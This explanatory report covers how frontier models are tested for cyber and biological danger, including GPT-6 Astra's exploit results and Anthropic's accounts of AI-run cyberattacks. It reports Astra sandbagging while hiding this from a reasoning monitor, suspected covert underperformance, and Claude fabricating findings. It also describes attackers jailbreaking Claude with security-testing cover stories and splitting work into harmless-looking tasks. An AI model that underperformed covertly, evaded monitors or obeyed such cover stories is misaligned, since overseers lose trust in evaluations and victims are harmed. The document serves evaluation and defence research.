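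OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be too high, because the model had seen old flaws during training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Infobae reports that Astra ran its own code in 31.5% of attempts on the new version.

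The drop from 100% to 31.5% is not all due to memory. If attempts were independent, a 31.5% chance of success per attempt would give an 85% chance of at least one success in five attempts. During these tests, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised.

The expert-supervised trials are closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, a copy of the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The supervising experts could stop the model or check its results, but not give it ideas. In the first trial, Astra broke through a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra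 gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The experts intervened in the browser trial to correct their own test, not Astra's reasoning, and the operating system trial involved no such correction. A better objection than this intervention is that the first Critical condition refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's experts describe two. Irregular's results help answer this, because they include previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let somebody without an account read and change arbitrary data.

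Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Still, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model's largest improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was on FrontierCyber. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's trials had web access and lasted up to 41 hours, so some of the difference between their results may come from how much each team did to draw out the model's abilities. The two teams also used different targets and defined "hardened" differently.

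The evaluation on AISI's hardened network is relevant to the other Critical condition, which covers complete attacks using novel strategies. EconoTimes describes it as a test of whether AI can mount novel attacks on such a network. Eleven successes without a failure strongly support OpenAI's rating, more than any single benchmark in the system card does.

The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra improves on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. Its success rate on the recent flaws was 53.5%, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol's was 50.5%, both well above GPT-6 Astra's. But thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement, and Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI didn't need an improvement to justify the rating, since GPT-6 Astra already had it.

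### The inability argument

Before a model reaches such results, its developer can defend releasing it simply by arguing that it couldn't carry out the attack even if it tried. OpenAI relied on this argument when it rated the GPT-5.6 models below Critical because they failed against hardened targets.

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Goemans and colleagues, provides a template for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The template starts from the claim that a model lacks the abilities that would make cyber risk unacceptable. It then breaks that claim down into ways the harm could happen, tasks that stand in for the necessary abilities, the conditions under which testers run those tasks, and the results.

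The reasoning behind a release then depends on four claims:

1. The harm requires certain abilities.
2. A model with those abilities would pass the tests.
3. The testers drew out the best the model could do.
4. The model did not hold back.

If all four are true, a model that fails the tests lacks the abilities and cannot cause the harm, but if any is false, the model may still be dangerous.

The last three claims together determine how likely the tests are to expose a dangerous model. Call that probability s. If models without the ability always fail, then

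P(able | failed) = P(able)(1 − s) / [P(able)(1 − s) + 1 − P(able)]

where P(able) is the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Suppose it is 30%. If the tests would expose a capable model 95% of the time, a failure reduces the probability to about 2%. Now suppose the second claim has a 90% chance of holding, the third 80% and the fourth 90%, each given the ones before it, and that a capable model is exposed only if all three hold. Then s is about 65%, and a failure reduces the probability only to about 13%. Each weakness looks tolerable, but together they leave more than six times the risk.

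### Where the argument can break

The first claim fails if there is an easier way to cause the harm than the one the developer considered. A model that can't attack hardened targets may still be able to attack a hospital running ten-year-old software. A developer may also assume that the model has to work alone, when a person could do the steps it can't.

The second claim is about whether a test resembles a real attack, and it matters whether the test is easier or harder. The Last Ones is easier than a comparable defended network. Failure on it is good evidence of inability, because a model that can't cross an undefended network will probably not cross a defended one. Success is much weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-run bank. Success on the hardened network is strong evidence of ability, but a model could fail there and still be able to rob thousands of ordinary companies.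 A developer who wants to argue that its model can't carry out an attack should therefore want it to fail easy tests, but the newest models pass them.

Realistic tests are also harder to repeat. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that tests with known solutions are easy to repeat but cover only flaws that somebody planted or documented. Searching for new flaws in live software is more realistic, but the outcome depends on the choice of system, timing and luck. Once a flaw is disclosed, it can't be reused for a clean test. A new flaw may also not lead to an attack, for instance because the vulnerable code never runs in the version people use. FrontierCyber tries to address these problems by putting real systems into a controlled environment.

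A model can fail a test before it reaches the part that the testers wanted to measure. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. It never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI was right not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking it.

### Drawing out what a model can do

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers see a model do and what it could do with more effort. This gap could undermine the third claim. GPT-5.5's sixth long task is a small but clear example, because the same model went from failing it to succeeding reliably when given a larger budget.

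Limited budgets are only one reason that tests understate what models can do. AISI says models could also do more with better software than its simple agent set-up. OpenAI tried several methods for GPT-6 Astra but still calls its results a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or different tools might reveal more. A tester may have only a few weeks before a release, while attackers can keep looking for better methods for as long as the model remains available.

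Refusals may cause the largest gap between a model's test score and its actual ability. A model trained to turn down dangerous requests can fail a test of dangerous abilities because it refuses to answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's 80% warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and a developer who reported only the lower one could claim that a model lacked an ability when it had mostly refused to answer. For its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI also uses a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse.

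Testers can also overstate a model's ability, as the recalled flaw on ExploitBench shows. This is safer for the public than understating it, since it leads a developer to add protection too early. But it can hide real progress if an old model and a new one both score 100% from memory.

### Models that recognise a test

The fourth claim assumes that the model tried. A model that recognises it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) might deliberately underperform (*sandbagging*).

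OpenAI tested whether it could catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging. When testers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both obeyed, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The testers then also told the models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and none of Astra's on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

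This shows that Astra can underperform without detection, not that it does so on its own initiative. When the testers told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and didn't tell it to evade the monitor, the monitor caught its sandbagging about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring. But the inability argument depends on positive evidence that a model tried, and monitors were supposed to provide much of that evidence.

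Outside testers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. AISI warned that this could undermine the monitoring it intends to use during cyber evaluations.

thezvi suspected GPT-6.2 Astra of underperforming in biology, partly because test results conflicted. The model's scores fell slightly on some tests, while another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He also sees possible signs of sandbagging in some of AISI's work. His suspicion is reasonable, but the evaluators used different tests, and models sometimes get slightly worse at one thing while improving at another.

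This doubt doesn't apply to high scores, because a model can't fake a working exploit against a real browser. OpenAI's finding that its models reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is therefore better supported than its conclusion that the same models don't reach it in biology.

### Tests that stop being useful

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test also can't support an inability argument, because the best models no longer fail it. OpenAI has retired two tests it used for the High cyber level because they were saturated. AISI's narrow tests are nearly saturated too. Mythos Preview solves all six of the longest tasks every time even with the token limit, and without the limit success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

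Developers then need harder tests, which take time to build, and a model may pass those too before anyone has worked out what a pass implies. The argument can also fail quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company gave it up for Astra after only a few days of new test results, along with expert assessments.

### What replaces inability

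Once a model can carry out a cyberattack alone, its developer has to argue that people won't be able to use it for one and that it won't carry one out unprompted. For Astra, OpenAI relies on layers of protection, starting with the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

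Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky. Monitoring covers more than single conversations, because a user can spread an attack over several sessions or accounts so that each request looks harmless. OpenAI judges these protections against three hypothetical disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour.

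It is harder to sustain the argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards than the argument that it is safe because it can't carry out an attack. A model that can't write an exploit can't write one for anyone, including someone who steals it. Safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. They also have to work every day against people who are trying to defeat them, whereas a developer can run a capability test once and publish the result.

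Stricter limits also make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks, according to Infobae, even though they are at least as capable of writing exploits.

### What a failed test is still good for

A failed test is still evidence about what a model is likely to do under similar conditions. If AISI's specialists can't get a model across an undefended network with 100 million tokens, a beginner using the same model with fewer tokens probably won't manage it either. This helps in assessing the risk from the many people who might download a tool and simply run it.

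One model's failure also makes another's success easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control on AISI's hardened network, scored zero, which shows that the network was not simply easy to attack. The result also gives some independent support to OpenAI's earlier claim that the model lacked this ability, at least against targets of that kind.

The result will, however, become outdated as models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would go from handling a quarter of the necessary task length to handling all of it in a little over nine months. A developer can update an existing model sooner than that, as the newer version of Mythos Preview shows.

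A model's failure when working alone is also weak evidence of how it would perform with an expert operating it. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps without help. A skilled intruder who could get it past where it stalled would already have had half the work done.

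## What human operators do in AI-run cyberattacks

Testers on a cyber range make a model work alone, but real attackers have no reason to do so. In the attacks that AI companies have disclosed, people have usually supplied whatever the model lacked. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, whose threat intelligence team investigates misuse of its Claude models, bans the accounts involved and publishes selected cases. Anthropic gives each group of attackers a label beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group".

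### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. The ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher.

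The operator wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. It contained a cover story about authorised security testing, the operator's preferred methods and a guide to which targets mattered most. Within those instructions, Claude made many of the decisions, including how to get into networks, which data to take and how much ransom to demand, based on its analysis of victims' finances.

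Anthropic later said people were still very much directing operations in this case. That is compatible with the earlier description, because a person can direct every session and still let the model decide how much to demand. But it makes attacks hard to rank on a single scale of autonomy, since this criminal delegated a decision that a more hands-off operator might have kept.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

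A month later Anthropic detected GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

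The group ran Claude Code inside a *framework*, ordinary software that split each attack into tasks, assigned them to several copies of the model and tracked the results. It also connected the model to hacking tools, most of them open source. People and the model divided the work as follows.

| Phase | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Chose the targets and presented the work as legitimate security testing | Very little |
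| 2. Reconnaissance | Gave general direction | Mapped the systems of several targets at once |
| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, then used them |
| 4. Spreading through the network | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened |
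| 5. Stealing data | Approved what to take | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |
| 6. Records and handover | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams | Documented the whole attack |

Anthropic timed two of these stages. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The model worked for roughly 18 to 30 minutes for each minute of the operator's attention. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise about 20 such jobs at once, though some would need attention at the same moment.

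Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Neither document defines what the percentages count. In the two timed examples, people contributed only about 3–5% of the total working time, so the percentages can't be shares of working time there.

"Tactical work" also excludes most of what happened before the first attack. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building the framework was the hardest part of the system and people had to do it. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people, but he did not consider it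 fully automatic.

The operators also had to get Claude to cooperate. They claimed to work for genuine cybersecurity firms, and the framework split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Part of the human contribution was therefore to secure acceptance, one of the five conditions for harm, which would not have been necessary with a model that never refused.

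The operators also had to verify Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made results up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude had listed a target's systems, it did not test them until a person had reviewed the list.

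*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that these inventions may explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published why the others failed, and some targets may have had good defences.

### What outsiders could not verify

Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, also points out that Anthropic published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Klein said Anthropic had shared such indicators privately with partners. That may have helped the partners, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's description.

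According to CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said outsiders did not know how often people had to intervene. They also did not know which tasks the AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. The second unknown matters for judging uplift. Attackers have long automated scanning, so some of Claude's 80–90% share may have replaced a script rather than a person.

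Academics disagreed about how much of this was new. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation a "hybrid model" under human direction and thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the individual attacks trivial but thought the AI's coordination of them was new. Both describe simple attacks that software coordinated while people supervised, but they differ on how much that coordination matters.

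Other critics doubted that the model would have cooperated at all. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes remarks to Ars Technica by the security specialist Dan Tentler, who asked why attackers should get results from these models that nobody else can. But jailbreaks had worked on leading models in AgentHarm a year earlier, and GTG-2002 had used a similar cover story that summer.

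Anthropic also corrected its post the day after publishing it. It originally wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, which proves that the requests were automated. But a simple program can send requests just as quickly, so the rate is not evidence that the AI had good judgement.

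Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator alarmed by the attack that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. A company that sells AI as powerful has an interest in stories about powerful AI. But Anthropic's report also says that Claude fabricated information and that most attacks failed, which a pure advertisement would probably have left out.

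*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, seems right to treat the campaign as a notable development while acknowledging that its impact is unknown. Claude Code could not have run the operation without the custom software around it, and the attackers relied on existing weaknesses such as unpatched systems, so good security would still have worked.

### The cases of September 2026

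Ten months after the espionage report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical of misuse.

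GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation whose description matches public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the operation's malware and, if so, modified it until it was no longer detected. In the phishing operation, the human mostly stepped in to refine the instructions for the automated workflows, but a person still made each targeting decision for intrusions.

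GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective, which steals data and demands payment not to publish it. These criminals gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it examine each system, write programs and work until it finished. The operators may often not have understood the victim's system at all. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

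The operators of another group, GTG-10007, still preferred to do some of the work themselves. They were Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates, and the group targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. The operators mostly developed the workflows, read the output and stepped in once there was a way into a network. The automated work covered foreign governments, but the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China.

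In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month without paying for the AI, using stolen *API keys*, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, adapting one successful attack to each. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never gained access to it.

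Anthropic concludes that the operating model it reported in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Greater autonomy mainly made attacks cheaper and more numerous.

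### What other companies have seen

According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking attacker used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS attributed the attacker's success to weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet, and found no sign that the attacker exploited flaws in the devices.

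The attacker had low to medium technical skill. AI wrote the plans and most of the tools. The commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network did not match the plan. Their notes recorded repeated failures against systems with up-to-date software. They could not repair a failed exploit or think of another way in, so they moved on to easier victims.

This case qualifies Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. AI let this person work at the scale of a much larger team but without such a team's skill, and the operator usually got stuck where the AI did. Amazon's evidence ends in February 2026, and better models may have removed some of those obstacles since then.

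Google has reported a faster attack with a similar division of labour. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a set of AI agents there. After this initial work by the attacker, the agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator.

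AI has also begun to contribute to work that used to require specialists. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first time the company had seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that defenders can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. If he is right, investigators learn very little just from knowing that an attacker used AI, and they need to know which steps the AI performed.

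### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what most attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and records 13,873 actions.

Most attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mostly malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) were used for *lateral movement*, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The balance shifted slightly over the year, as tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%.

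Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Because the points are added, an account still scores above zero if one component is missing, as with working malware that nobody has yet used. The scores are therefore useful for deciding whom to investigate, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that they don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

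The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring partly explains this difference, because a model that acts inside a victim's network contributes more, and could do more harm, than one that writes a program for later use.

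GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but some low-risk accounts used more than 30. The software that chained the techniques together set it apart, and Klein said this was the part of the operation that took people the most effort. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for such software, so an investigator who counted techniques would have missed it.

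The sample is biased. It includes only accounts that used Claude, were caught, and left enough detail for the researchers to classify their methods, so it omits attackers who use open-weight models or another company's service instead. It is also less likely to include a careful operator who makes each request look harmless than a careless one. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. The study also reports that the total number of attackers is growing, but its figures can't show this because they are shares of a selected group.

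Evidence from other companies is a useful check on Anthropic's because it has different gaps. Amazon found an attacker's files on an exposed server, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations inside victims' networks. These sources can reveal attackers that an AI company missed. Like Anthropic's evidence, they suggest that AI now does much of the work while people still set up the operation.

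### Which human functions are necessary

People played eight roles in these cases. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether a comparable attack could have gone ahead without a person in that role, given the models the attackers had.

| Function | What people supplied | Was a person necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | A wish for money, intelligence or political effect | Yes, in these cases |
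| Target | A list of victims or a type of victim | Only when the victim's identity mattered |
| Access and infrastructure | Accounts, servers, payment or stolen keys, and the framework | Yes, at the start |
| Cooperation | A cover story, and tasks that looked harmless | Only if the model would otherwise refuse |
| Checking | Tests of the model's claims | Partly |
| Repair | Better instructions, and a way round unexpected obstacles | Often, against good defences |
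| Approval | Permission to attack, spread or take data | Mostly caution |
| Making use of the result | Extortion, sale, publication or intelligence analysis | Depends on the aim |

Target selection is easy to automate for an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit. The Amazon case began with mass scanning, and GTG-10007's reconnaissance software added to its own target list after each round. But a spy agency has to choose its targets, because data from the wrong ministry is useless to it.

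Access and infrastructure are harder to do without, although people may have to provide them only once. In 2025, GTG-1002 built its own framework, but by 2026 GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 were using publicly available ones. Once an operation is running, it can acquire some of its own resources, such as stolen API keys that replace paid ones. After GTG-50020 stole a victim's keys, its attacks switched to them automatically. Somebody still has to start the operation with a working account and a computer.

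How much human checking an attack needs depends on what has to be checked. A program can test whether a password works. GTG-50020's workflow retested findings before adding them to a report, and GTG-10007's workflow tested exploits on copies of the product. The false credentials that hindered GTG-1002 are therefore probably a temporary obstacle. Judging whether a stolen plan is genuine and worth having is much harder to automate, especially if the model judging it is the one that made the mistake.

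Human approval looks more like a choice, since nothing technical prevented GTG-1002's framework from continuing without it. One of GTG-50020's systems searched for flaws and exploited them without supervision. But the pause for approval before each escalation also gave people a chance to catch errors, so removing it would have made some attacks fail or attract attention. A state that attacked the wrong victim could also cause a diplomatic incident. Operators can abandon this caution when they are in a hurry or don't mind getting caught.

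Of the operator's jobs, making use of the result varies most between attacks. A ransom has to reach someone who can spend it, and stolen intelligence is worthless until somebody acts on it. But an attack meant to stop a power company's computers is complete when they stop, so a saboteur has one job fewer than a thief or a spy.

### How the harm compares with a catastrophe

Anthropic and Amazon mention no deaths or injuries in their accounts of these attacks. The amounts of money are also far below the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If all 17 of GTG-2002's victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. GTG-50020 sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data from one intrusion, at most 0.25% of the threshold.

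Ransoms are only part of the damage, however. ShinyHunters affiliates got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. As an illustration, if a breach of 50 million records cost $20 per passenger in fraud, repairs and new documents, the total would be $1 billion, though a court might not count all of those costs as property losses. Losses from theft on this scale could still come much closer to the legal threshold than the ransoms do, but not to the $100 billion in Saeri and colleagues' survey.

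GTG-1002's operators also approved each major escalation, which a court could well consider "meaningful" human intervention. If so, an incident could fall outside the legal definition because the attacker was cautious, however badly it harmed the victim.

Attacks on some of the targets could have caused physical harm. GTG-2002's victims included emergency services, and GTG-50014's operators claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as their claim. Nearly all of the attackers wanted money, information or exposure of their opponents, and thieves seeking a ransom or spies trying to stay hidden have good reason to avoid physical damage. The low level of physical harm is therefore weak evidence that the same people and models could not have caused more.

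## Biological and chemical weapons and the work that needs human hands

The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases could do everything on a computer. Making a biological or chemical weapon also requires obtaining materials, handling them and producing something that still works outside the laboratory. A language model can't do any of this itself, so a person or a machine has to, and either can fail in ways the instructions don't cover.

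### How laboratory work differs from hacking

A living sample is harder for an attacker to get and keep than a computer program, which can be copied for free and restored from a backup. The sample dies under the wrong conditions and may be irreplaceable. Sellers of materials and equipment may also want to know who is buying. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, but warned that it was not absolute.

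Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes as the important, unwritten details that people learn by watching others. For example, almost every step in biology involves moving liquid between containers, and a beginner can do this slightly wrong all day without noticing. Written procedures also have to be adapted to the local equipment and even the local water.

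Mistakes take much longer to discover in laboratory work than in software. Stef van Grieken, who runs a protein-engineering company, says of software in R&D World's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom*, "The code is there and it works or it doesn't." An agent that tests a program every five minutes gets nearly 100 attempts in a working day. If an experiment takes a week, 100 attempts take about two years, and a failed experiment rarely shows why it failed.

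A laboratory mistake can also poison or infect the person who makes it, and a visit to hospital may end the whole project.

A chemical weapon doesn't multiply, so the number of victims depends heavily on how much of it the attacker can make and disperse. A contagious disease, however, could in principle grow from a small release into a pandemic. Biological weapons are therefore the greater worry for anyone concerned about attacks that kill a million people, but a chemical attack could meet SB 53's much lower threshold.

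### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard this work can be even for a group with money. In the early 1990s it had its own buildings, scientifically trained members and leaders who wanted to kill on a huge scale. It worked on biological weapons for years and tried several times to release them, but investigators have not confirmed any deaths from these attempts.

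Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons did kill people. An attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight, and one on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed at least 13 and injured thousands, dozens of them severely. The group had planned to cause far more casualties, but the deaths and severe injuries in Tokyo were probably enough to exceed SB 53's casualty threshold.

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from Aum's failures. A sceptic can point out that the group's scientists could read technical literature and still failed, which suggests that they didn't lack information. But secrecy also cut them off from outside colleagues who might have spotted their mistakes, and a capable model could offer that kind of criticism without bringing in another person who might talk to the police. One group's failures aren't enough to establish which problem mattered more, but researchers can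 test whether a chatbot helps beginners in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how much language models help novices in biology, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

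Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. They received no written procedures or training on the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

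| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

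After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect or even lowering the chance of success. They estimated the probability that AI helped at about 86%.

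The upper end of the interval is more informative. If mid-2025 chatbots had made beginners ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the trial would probably have shown it.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about the chance of completing the whole sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Only nine people succeeded in total, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 9.1%. Given how few people succeeded without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

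The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, whereas an attacker might have years.

The comparison group's result is also a reason for caution, because five beginners completed the core tasks without AI. This suggests that the need for practical skill doesn't stop every amateur, though it doesn't mean the five could have made a weapon.

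One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models tested in the trial. The forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. The forum is therefore unlikely to have influenced the main result.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that text can't teach manual skills. The participants' opinions give this some support, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A second review of the records in November 2026 produced another explanation.

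In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on the DNA task, which includes choosing the right pieces from a collection. A chatbot ought to be good at that choice, because it can be made entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

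The bad advice probably had a smaller effect than this suggests, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful than the others and therefore also better at lab work. Still, mistakes on paper clearly caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill.

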